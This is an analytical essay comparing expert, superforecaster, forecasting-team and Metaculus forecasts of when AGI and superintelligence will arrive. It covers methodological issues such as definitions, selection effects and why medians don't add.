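Most of the gap between the groups disappeared when they forecast the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The skeptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the millennium, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. Some of the agreement arises because the thousand-year question covers milder outcomes than the question about 2100, but the groups evidently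 differed more about the speed of change than about the eventual outcome.

The best evidence for the base-rate explanation is that the two groups used different historical comparisons. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. It is hard to settle which comparison is right by learning more about AI.

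The concerned group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this was a side effect of the two positions, because skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will come. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when they are necessary, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that the concerned group's argument is wrong too. The same reader suspected the group of wanting to believe it, because its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right.

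That reply would be stronger if superforecasters had earned their track records by forecasting technological revolutions, because the groups disagree about whether the habit of expecting slow change suits AI. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, since both groups considered "whether my peers change their minds" a highly informative crux. This could reflect sensible deference to informed colleagues or loyalty to a group.

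### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), recruits a much wider range of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey in which panelists get new questions about once a month. It completed ten rounds, or "waves", between the summer of 2025 and July 2026. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from policy think tanks.

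LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can measure changes of opinion separately from changes in membership. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

LEAP asked for AGI dates in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition, which is one of the most demanding in use. A commercially available AI system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It can't cost more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. There is no robotics test, but a single stubborn occupation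 could delay the date by years. (A footnote in the same post paraphrases the definition as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a different standard.)

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. This calculation treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both.

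The question also depends on a vote, as did an earlier part of the survey. There, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, asked what share of panelists would choose each description in 2030, and reported the answers as the chances of each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the forum user titotal, showed that the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario isn't the probability of that scenario. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will say "rapid" and 70% "moderate" should answer 30% for "rapid", even though she sees no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the problem didn't affect its major findings.

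The AGI question avoids this error by asking for the probability of a majority. It still asks what panelists will say, but LEAP is planned to last only three years, so most panelists presumably answered as if voters in a hypothetical later vote would apply the written definition.

LEAP has published at least two rounds since then, but neither included a new AGI date. Wave 9 covered risks. Wave 10, which ended on 7 July 2026, covered benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Even assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

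### Whether the gap has closed

The old gap on timelines has closed, at least between these two panels. The three-year difference between them is too small to show that the gap has reversed, given that the experts' quartiles are 26 years apart and LEAP has few superforecasters. If individual panelists' dates had a standard deviation of 15 years (a guess), chance alone would often produce a difference of about three years with as many respondents as in Wave 2.

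Superforecasters probably account for most of the change. In 2022 they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. In 2026 they gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047, under a definition that Bostrom might well have considered too strict. The experts' figure for 2050 fell from 45.5% to 40%, a small change given that the question was different and the group of experts was very different. The 2022 figure came from at most 15 experts, while fewer than half the LEAP experts in Wave 2 were computer scientists or worked in industry. The superforecasters are the better group to compare across the two studies, because both studies drew them from people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

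When LEAP repeated its question on the importance of AI, the same people gave higher answers. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the election forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised the level they expected AI to reach by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between the groups by about half. In the first round, superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest outcome was "technology of the decade". Nine months later, it was "technology of the century", which most experts also chose.

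On some questions, superforecasters now predict faster progress or greater risk than experts do. In Wave 8, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts. As recently as December 2025, the institute had found that experts tended to predict more progress when the groups disagreed.

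The base-rate explanation can account for this convergence, because superforecasters now have four more years of rapid progress to include in their base rates. The knowledge explanation can too, because it has become hard to follow the news without learning about AI. A more detailed definition may also have helped narrow the gap, but the size of the superforecasters' shift suggests that they changed their minds.

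Self-selection probably explains part of the gap on risk. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. LEAP's median expert gives 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid, so their overall estimate should fall between those figures, and is likely to be well below 12% unless they consider rapid progress almost certain. LEAP's panel is broader, with more economists and policy researchers, so a lower estimate is what we would expect if self-selection had raised the earlier one. Four years of new evidence may also have changed opinions.

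### How LEAP's near-term forecasts have turned out

Most LEAP questions are still open, but early results show AI moving faster than forecasters expected, as in the 2022 tournament. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

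However, a reader pointed out that the problem set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% was five correct answers. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts had in effect predicted two correct answers for 2026 and five for 2030, so they were still badly wrong about 2026, but by only three problems.

Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, has compared more of the panel's forecasts with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives an even higher LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. Some of the other comparisons are:

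| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | about 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |

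Todd says superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the past 18 months, while experts did somewhat better. He attributes his own errors partly to assuming that progress would slow back toward its pre-2024 pace. He also assumed that benchmark scores rise linearly, but going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who assume this will expect a low score to stay low for years.

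Todd's comparison is biased toward finding forecasts too low, because by October a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low but not too high. The work-tasks question avoids this bias because its fixed date had already passed, and forecasters missed by a modest amount on that question. According to Todd, forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

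Forecasts of how long a task AI can handle, as measured by METR, also haven't reached their deadline. When Wave 8 opened, the best system could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was slightly below both medians, but most of the predicted increase had already happened with more than seven months left.

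People who follow AI benchmarks closely can do better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a separate survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the 40.7% that AI reached. Todd's forecast for a year later was lower than that, and he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. The survey's respondents were also close on several other benchmarks, though they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. This favors the knowledge explanation, but the useful knowledge seems to be about recent AI results, which people who work in the field don't necessarily follow.

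One of LEAP's longer-range forecasts may also prove too cautious. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't yet validated it, and Todd expects validation could take several years.

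## Forecasts by professional forecasting teams

Some AGI forecasts come from small teams with strong forecasting records who study the question together, usually at a client's request. The most quoted is from Samotsvety, a group that became known through online forecasting tournaments. In January 2023, eight of its members gave on average a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2041. Three months earlier, superforecasters in the XPT had given a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Both groups had excellent records on short-term questions, so we can't tell from their records alone which forecast to believe.

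### How a team differs from a crowd

Forecasting teams choose their members, whereas Metaculus' general AI question is open to anyone and has drawn about 1,900 forecasters. According to Samotsvety (2022), Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the group after competing together on Foretell, a forecasting site later renamed INFER. They then invited people with strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, a public site where the company Good Judgment also finds new superforecasters. Some members joined through social connections.

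Samotsvety's results are impressive. Its *Team achievements* reports that the group won INFER's 2021 season with a relative score of −3.26, compared with −0.89 for the runner-up (lower is better). Twelve of the 16 members listed give their scores on Good Judgment Open, and their average squared errors were 18% to 37% below the median. Half of the 16 are superforecasters. The group also lists a fourth-place finish on a betting site, but this is weaker evidence of skill because it resulted from a single large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

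Before the 2022 forecast, the team spent a few weekly meetings on a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, about whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Members short of time skimmed it or watched a presentation. Lifland guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done as much work. He gave his team's forecasts more weight than a superforecaster average, though he admitted he was biased in that comparison, and he gave Metaculus little weight.

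Discussion before forecasting spreads knowledge through a team, but it can spread a persuasive mistake just as well. Good Judgment has tried to limit this by having people forecast alone first and debate afterward. Its article *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* calls superforecasting a "team-based process" rather than a synonym for being good at forecasting. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) makes a related complaint about ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, because the human participants faced many questions under severe time limits and didn't work in teams. Good Judgment sells team forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument.

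A small team can publish every member's forecast, as Samotsvety did in 2023. Readers can then separate disagreement between members from each member's own uncertainty, which they can't do with the Metaculus curve.

### Samotsvety's two forecasts

The team made the first forecast in September 2022 at the request of the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The foundation defined AGI roughly as AI that changes the world as much as cheap, complete substitutes for human labor would. Eleven members gave a 32% chance of this within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Individual answers ranged from 10% to 70% for 20 years and from 45% to 80% for 2100.

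To combine the answers, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest, converted the rest to odds, and took their geometric mean. For example, a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 1 to 3, or 25%, whereas the ordinary average of the probabilities is 30%. The geometric mean gives more influence to confident forecasts, and dropping the extremes keeps one very confident person from dominating.

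The second forecast was for Epoch's review of AGI timelines. The members met on 21 January 2023 and used a different definition of AGI, based on a Metaculus question. A system had to be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. It would pass if at least half the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the human participants. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* gives eight members' forecasts, and the table shows ordinary averages of them.

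| | Earliest or lowest | Mean | Latest or highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 20% | 31% | 40% |
| Chance by 2050 | 44% | 63% | 75% |
| Chance by 2100 | 67% | 81% | 93% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2034 | 2041 | 2060 |
| Year with a 90% chance (six members) | 2075 | 2164 | 2250 |

Two late answers raise the mean to 2041. Six of the eight members put their 50% date before 2040, and the median is 2038. The other two members missing from the last row thought the chance of AGI would never reach 90%, because some other catastrophe might come first.

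Most of the uncertainty lies within each member's forecast. The members' 50% dates span 26 years, but one member's forecast alone runs from a 50% chance by 2037 to a 90% chance by 2250. The post also gives a "95% CI" of 16% to 45% for the chance of AGI by 2030. This is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the eight answers, so it describes how much the members differ from one another, though readers could easily take it as a range that probably contains the right answer. The same formula gives an interval for the 90% date that begins in 2008.

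The group's forecast moved from a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years to a 50% chance by 2041, a large change for four months. The members attributed it to more thinking, time spent using the latest AI systems, and news such as Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI. Some still gave weight to statistical methods that start from how long people have tried to build AGI without success, but the group overall had shifted to imagining progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without such a war.

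The change of definition makes it uncertain how far the forecasts moved. In a comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a reader pointed out that an AI could pass the Turing test but have little economic effect, perhaps because it is expensive or regulated. Judges might also still be able to identify an AI that had already transformed the economy. The post's instruction to follow the definition "in spirit" avoids silly edge cases but leaves each forecaster to decide what that means.

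Even after this selection and discussion, the team's date was close to the open crowd's. At the end of October 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was 2040, and its test for general AI also required robotics.

### One forecast, three versions

While updating Epoch's review, David Atkinson fitted a gamma distribution to each Samotsvety member's answers and then combined them, which gave 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050, 89% by 2100 and a median of 2043. A gamma distribution leaves no probability that AGI never arrives, which probably explains part of the higher figure for 2100. 80,000 Hours quotes the 28% figure and lists Samotsvety's definition as the same four-part test that Metaculus uses, although the team's test did not include robotics, exams or programming.

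A third version almost certainly repeats the January 2023 forecast with the wrong year. TechBullion (2026) says that eight Samotsvety forecasters updated their estimates in January 2026 and expected AGI much sooner than they had in 2022, when they gave it a 32% chance within 20 years. The article gives no new probabilities or dates from them, and the month, the number of forecasters and the comparison with 2022 all match the January 2023 post. 80,000 Hours, which revised its review in February 2026, still lists the 2023 forecast as Samotsvety's.

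The mistake matters because three years without AGI should change the numbers. About 10 of the 31 percentage points for 2030 were for dates up to 2026. If the members had ruled out those dates and learned nothing else, their forecast for 2030 would have fallen to 21/90, or 23%, and their median would have moved later, to the mid-2040s. But they have learned much else since. FutureSearch, a company that tracks individual forecasters' dates, reports that Lifland moved his later between 2025 and 2026, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. These changes don't show what the whole team would forecast now.

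### Superforecasters on commission

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and forecast when AGI would arrive. In September 2022, 21 reviewers, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, worked alone. The company then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge one another and more superforecasters could join. In May 2023, the median of everyone's latest forecasts was a 12% chance that AGI would exist by January 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

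In their answers about the report, the reviewers gave an 80% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at powerful tasks such as research and strategy, and that can plan with a good understanding of the world. Carlsmith had given 65%, so the reviewers weren't especially skeptical of the technology. But their forecast that AGI would exist by then was only half as high as their 80%. Some of that gap presumably comes from AGI requiring a wider range of abilities, and some from doubt that people will build everything they could.

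The median on the feasibility question rose from 67.5% before the debate to 80%. The discussion may have contributed to the rise, but new people had also joined in the meantime, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The Swift Centre, a nonprofit with a panel of superforecasters and finance professionals, does similar work but doesn't appear to have published a date for AGI. According to *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, it had received $2 million from the Future Fund, an FTX charity, by July 2022. The forecasts listed in UnHerd's *Swift Centre Forecasters* are about war between India and Pakistan, Russian use of nuclear weapons and catching monkeypox.

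### Why Samotsvety expected AGI sooner

| Group | Date | What has to happen | By 2030 | By about 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | Sep 2022 | Transformation equal to replacing human labor | – | 32% | – | 73% |
| XPT superforecasters | Oct 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% | – | – | 75% |
| XPT superforecasters | Nov 2022 – Feb 2023 | Transformation equal to replacing human labor | – | – | 13% | – |
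| Samotsvety | Jan 2023 | Adversarial Turing test | 31% | – | – | 81% |
| Good Judgment | May 2023 | AGI exists | – | 12% | 40% | 60% |

Different criteria can't explain the whole gap between Samotsvety's forecasts and the XPT's. The XPT's follow-up survey, which Hadshar describes, used almost the same definition as Samotsvety's first forecast. Samotsvety gave 32% by 2042, while the median XPT superforecaster gave only 13% by 2070. The release of ChatGPT can't explain the gap either, because Samotsvety made its forecast before the release and the survey ran mostly after it. The criteria do matter when comparing Samotsvety's 31% for 2030 with the XPT's 1%, because those figures are for very different tests.

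**Time spent** on the subject is a more promising explanation, but more reading doesn't reliably produce earlier dates. The Good Judgment reviewers studied a long report on AI, and their 40% by 2070 is three times the XPT survey's figure. But Samotsvety read the same report and gave AGI by the early 2040s more than twice the chance that Good Judgment did. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, most of them superforecasters, hardly changed their forecasts after long study, though they were forecasting catastrophe rather than AGI's arrival.

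Technical knowledge seems to explain a little of the difference between forecasts. About five of Samotsvety's 11 forecasters in 2022 had some AI expertise, but the bar for expertise was modest. Lifland's consisted of research in his last undergraduate year and a job applying AI to reasoning. In a rough comparison of Good Judgment's reviewers, the ten AI experts gave an initial median probability of 75% that powerful planning AI would be feasible by 2070, while the other 11 reviewers gave 60%. But the experts ranged from 9% to 91.5% and the others from 5% to 90%, so knowing a reviewer's group would have been little help in guessing their answer.

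The remaining possible explanation for the gap with Good Judgment is **self-selection**. Six of the 11 Samotsvety forecasters were already highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, before they joined. Lifland calculated that the other five gave AGI within 20 years an average chance of 26%, compared with 32% for the full group. For AGI by 2100, their average was slightly higher than the full group's, at 77% compared with 73%. Ties to the movement therefore account for perhaps six points of the 20-point gap, although one forecaster can easily shift an average of five.

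A broader kind of selection is harder to rule out. All 11 had joined a group that spends evenings on reports about AI risk, and the 2023 post says members who found AI interesting may have been more likely to take part. Interest in AI probably explains more of the gap than any other factor, partly because it also leads people to spend time learning about the subject. The interested forecasters weren't necessarily wrong. By 2026, superforecasters in LEAP had a median of 2047, conditional on AGI arriving this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That is much closer to Samotsvety's 2041 than to the 2060 that XPT superforecasters had given for advanced AI.

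### What a record on short questions shows

Samotsvety acknowledges that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months. That record is good evidence that members notice relevant facts, avoid overconfidence and change their minds at a sensible pace, which should help with any forecast. But forecasters learn how much weight to give each kind of argument by seeing how their forecasts turn out, and nobody has had that feedback on forecasts of new technologies made 20 years ahead.

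A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives little weight to the XPT superforecasters, partly because they earned that title by forecasting near-term political events. The same objection applies to Samotsvety, whose members were selected for the same skill. The two groups gave very different answers to nearly the same question, so at least one must have been far off despite its record.

Astral Codex Ten suggests a reason why exceptional forecasters might be especially good at predicting AGI. Chance decides much of a football game, which limits how well even a perfect analyst could predict it. But when AGI arrives may depend mostly on facts that someone with a deep understanding of AI and economics could already know. If so, a forecaster could beat the crowd by a wide margin on AGI, but would need an understanding of the technology that a high score on election questions doesn't demonstrate.

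The best evidence would be dated AI forecasts from the same people, but Samotsvety has published very few. When a reader asked in 2023 whether the members also made short-term AI forecasts, Yagudin replied that he had recorded some "soft expectations" about the next generation of language models and had encouraged others to do so, but didn't intend to share his on the forum. The XPT superforecasters did publicly forecast AI benchmarks, and their forecasts were far too low. Without similar forecasts from Samotsvety, readers can't check whether its earlier AGI dates were accompanied by better short-term predictions.

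The 2023 table includes a few dates that have already passed. Three members gave AGI a 10% chance by 2025, and no system has publicly passed their Turing test. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this counts neither for nor against them. Good Judgment's first date, 2043, has not yet passed. In a separate project, Lifland helped write AI 2027, a detailed scenario whose forecast gave roughly a 25% chance of superhuman AI programmers arriving in 2027.

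The first substantial test of these forecasts is 2030, when AGI's arrival would be much stronger evidence than its absence. A reader who trusts Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters equally, ignoring the difference in their definitions, should favor Samotsvety by 31 to 1 if AGI arrives by then. If it doesn't, the reader's trust in Samotsvety should fall only from 50% to 41%.

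## Forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence

In October 2026, Metaculus users' median forecast was that the first superintelligent AI would come 28 months after the first weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. The three forecasts seem to contradict one another, because a superintelligence should be able to do everything the general AI question requires, but most of the apparent contradiction comes from adding medians.

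### What the question asks

The question, by the Metaculus user casens, opened on 30 December 2021 and can take forecasts until 2150. Forecasters estimate the time between the creation of a weak AGI and the first AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans at that task. The start date is presumably the one that settles the weak AGI question, which has four modest tests. Examples of the tasks include psychotherapy, cooking, physical sports and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI can design other systems to do the tasks, such as a robot footballer, and a skill counts if the AI could acquire it in less than seven days with the resources that other AI systems of its time have.

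This definition depends more on the range of an AI's abilities than on how far they exceed those of humans. A system that only equaled the best human at everything would qualify, but one that doubled the pace of physics would not if it couldn't produce a robot that plays top-level tennis.

The interval starts when a system meets a checklist of criteria, but it ends when the media and historians agree that a system is superintelligent, which doesn't require anyone to test it. They might well agree because of the system's desk work, long before anyone checks physical skills such as tennis.

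The interval's start date can also change retroactively, because Metaculus may date weak AGI from either a system's announcement or a later demonstration that it meets the conditions. If the two were 15 months apart, the choice between them would change the interval's length by more than half the median forecast.

### How the forecast has moved

Matthew Barnett wrote a companion question in May 2020 on the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle". An oracle is usually an AI that answers questions and doesn't act in the world, so it presumably needs no robots. The earliest figure in the table comes from *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, an undated forum post that quotes arrival dates close to those of spring 2023. All medians and quartiles are in months.

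| Date of reading | To superintelligence | Forecasters | To an oracle | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2023 | 25.8 | – | – | – | *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* |
| Oct 2024 | – | – | 20.8 | – | Metaculus |
| Nov 2024 | 42.2 (12.1–142) | 283 | – | – | Metaculus |
| Dec 2024 | – | – | 19.7 (4.5–119) | 231 | Metaculus |
| Early 2025 | – | – | 19.1 (5.0–98) | 233 | Metaculus |
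| Jul 2025 | 29.9 (8.2–120) | 320 | – | – | Metaculus |
| Late Oct 2025 | 32.8 (9.5–135) | 332 | 22.4 (5.0–159) | 240 | Metaculus |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 28.1 (8.5–117) | 357 | – | – | Metaculus |

The median forecast of this time is a third shorter than in November 2024 but slightly longer than in 2023. It may have been even shorter before 2023. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a forum discussion, quotes a reader who was puzzled that the Metaculus forecast put superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. The comment is probably from 2022, because the median for general AI was 2038 at the time. A plausible reason for the rise is that language models began to pass parts of the weak AGI test without seeming close to superintelligent, so forecasters came to see the threshold for weak AGI as low.

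Changes of a few months mean little because so few people produce them. Metaculus' weighting gives about half the total weight to the newest 25 of the 357 standing entries. Between October 2025 and October 2026, 25 people joined, so the forecast could have dropped from 32.8 to 28.1 months even if no existing forecaster had changed their mind.

The oracle question has fewer forecasters, and its forecast is more volatile. Between early 2025 and late October, it gained seven forecasters and its upper quartile rose by about five years, from 98 months to 159. Forecasters then gave a 25% chance that an oracle would take more than 13 years and a 25% chance that superintelligence would take more than 11. If any superintelligent AI would also count as an oracle, an oracle can't arrive later than superintelligence, so the two forecasts contradict each other slightly, by about two percentage points.

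### Why the medians don't add

Suppose a forecaster thinks weak AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2028 or 2034, and that superintelligence is equally likely to follow one, two or ten years later. If the two are independent, there are nine equally likely outcomes:

| | 1 year later | 2 years later | 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak AGI in 2027** | 2028 | 2029 | 2037 |
| **Weak AGI in 2028** | 2029 | 2030 | 2038 |
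| **Weak AGI in 2034** | 2035 | 2036 | 2044 |

The median arrival year for weak AGI is 2028 and the median wait from then to superintelligence is two years, which add up to 2030. But only four of the nine outcomes fall in 2030 or earlier, and the median for superintelligence is 2035. Superintelligence arrives early only if both steps are reasonably quick, so a long delay at either one makes it late. When both forecasts have long right tails, the median of the total is usually later than the sum of the two medians.

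The forecasts of October 2026 have very long right tails. Combining them in the same way, with the probability spread smoothly between the quartiles, puts the median for superintelligence in about 2032 rather than January 2030. That is more than a year after the general AI median of November 2030. Superintelligence is also less likely than general AI by the other quartile dates, as it should be. It has about a 19% chance by late March 2028, compared with 25% for general AI, and about a 63% chance by October 2036, compared with 75%.

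This calculation assumes that the length of the interval does not depend on when it starts, which few forecasters would accept. Someone who expects rapid progress will tend to expect both an early weak AGI and a short wait afterward. If the two were perfectly correlated, only the diagonal of the table above would remain (2028, 2030 and 2044), and the median would be 2030 after all. With the actual forecasts, perfect correlation would imply a 50% chance of superintelligence by early January 2030, compared with only about 42% for general AI by the same date. The gap would be larger at the lower quartile, with a 25% chance of superintelligence by June 2027 and about 11% for general AI.

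Early arrival of AGI can also go with a longer wait for superintelligence. If a small team trains a model specifically for the four weak tests and passes them in 2027, the interval starts early but superintelligence is no closer. On balance, early arrival probably goes with shorter waits, but only loosely, which would leave the three forecasts roughly consistent, or inconsistent by a few points.

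### The robot and the crowd

The definition of general AI requires a robot to build a plastic model Ferrari, but the definition of superintelligence requires much harder physical skills. Read literally, a superintelligence could produce a champion footballer in a week, so it could also assemble the model. The model car requirement is therefore a weaker explanation for the odd order of the dates than it looks, though it is a common one.

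Robotics can explain the order of the forecast dates only if forecasters picture superintelligence as software and expect the media to do the same. They can then consistently expect the world to recognize a superintelligence in January 2030 and a robot to finish the car that November. Answers to other Metaculus questions suggest that many people have something milder than the written definition in mind. The October 2026 curve gives roughly a 60% chance of superintelligence within five years of weak AGI. Yet the median forecasts on the same page are that, five years after AGI, two-fifths of Americans will still be in work and 6.5% of the world's people will be in extreme poverty. Those questions may start from a stronger AGI, which would make the figures even more surprising. But few people answered them, so the figures may just reflect the opinions of different people from those who forecast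 superintelligence.

The crowds differ as well, since the interval question has only about a fifth as many forecasters as either arrival-date question. Some replies to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* make this point, and one adds that people forget to update all their forecasts. Another suggests that the traders are too few and too poorly motivated to exploit an arbitrage opportunity, but forecasters on Metaculus don't trade. Metaculus scores each question separately and doesn't reward consistency between answers, so an inconsistency can last for years.

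The problem is larger than the post suggests. Its author subtracted the median date for weak AGI (April 2026) from the median date for general AI (January 2031), got 57 months, and asked why Metaculus' forecast for "the difference between the two" was only 25.8 months. That forecast was for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, which should take at least as long to arrive as general AI.

Adding 25.8 months to that weak median gives June 2028, about 32 months before the general AI median at the time. The gap was about 35 months in October 2025 and ten months a year later. It narrowed because the general AI median moved 31 months earlier over that year, while the sum moved only six months earlier. If the people forecasting the interval had become as optimistic as those forecasting general AI, their estimate should have fallen by much more than 14%. The agreement in October 2026 is therefore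 partly luck, and it could disappear the next time the general AI median moves.

### When people dispute the starting line

A conditional forecast applies only if some other event happens first, and it is easiest to interpret when everyone will recognize that event, such as an election. A forecast of what happens "after a weak AGI is created" is harder to interpret because it has no obvious starting point.

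Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence in January 2032. One thinks that a model from January 2026 already met the conditions for weak AGI and that Metaculus will eventually backdate the answer, and so should enter 72 months. The other expects the first qualifying system in January 2029 and should enter 36 months. They agree on when superintelligence will arrive and disagree only about a ruling on past chatbots and an Atari game, but on the published curve they appear to disagree about how fast AI will improve. Conversely, two forecasters who both enter 28 months may expect superintelligence in different years, such as 2029 and 2045.

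If an easier test dates AGI a month earlier, the interval grows by a month, assuming superintelligence arrives at the same time. But the interval could shrink to almost nothing if nobody has a capable model play Montezuma's Revenge, because Metaculus may then not recognize a weak AGI until something far more powerful exists. In July 2025, the forecast on casens' question put the chance of a wait of less than a day at 1.2%.

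Some of Manifold's markets define the starting point even more loosely. One relies on monthly user polls on whether AGI exists, which don't define the term. The six-month period starts in the first month with more "yes" than "no" answers, and the market resolves "yes" if users declare in a similar poll during that period that superintelligence exists. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought that weak AGI existed. The market could resolve "yes" without any further progress in AI if enough users changed their interpretation of "AGI" and "superintelligence".

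Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* asks for superintelligence, and major social, political or environmental change caused by it, within six months of the first AGI. The price for this happening before 2030 was 42% in March 2025 and 20% in February 2026. With only about 20 traders, neither figure deserves much weight. (In March, "before 2030" and "after 2030 or never" added up to 118%.)

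The price on that market depends on when AGI arrives as well as on takeoff speed, so even heavy trading would not make it a forecast of speed alone. A price of 20% could come from traders who see a 40% chance of AGI before 2030 and a 50% chance of a fast takeoff if that happens, or from traders who put those chances at 80% and 25%. The main advantage of the Metaculus interval question is that it separates takeoff speed from AGI's arrival date.

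A conditional forecast can also become impossible to score when the deadline in its condition passes. In October 2025, Metaculus still displayed a forecast of 53% existential risk if AGI arrived between October 2022 and December 2024, compared with 40% for 2025–2029 and 29% for the 2030s. The first window had closed without any generally accepted AGI, so the 53% forecast can't be scored unless a judge later decides that a system from those years qualified. The falling percentages also suggest that the 104 forecasters considered an earlier AGI more dangerous. This could reflect a belief that early arrival goes with a fast takeoff, but it could equally reflect having less time to prepare.

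### Where the median lies among takeoff forecasts

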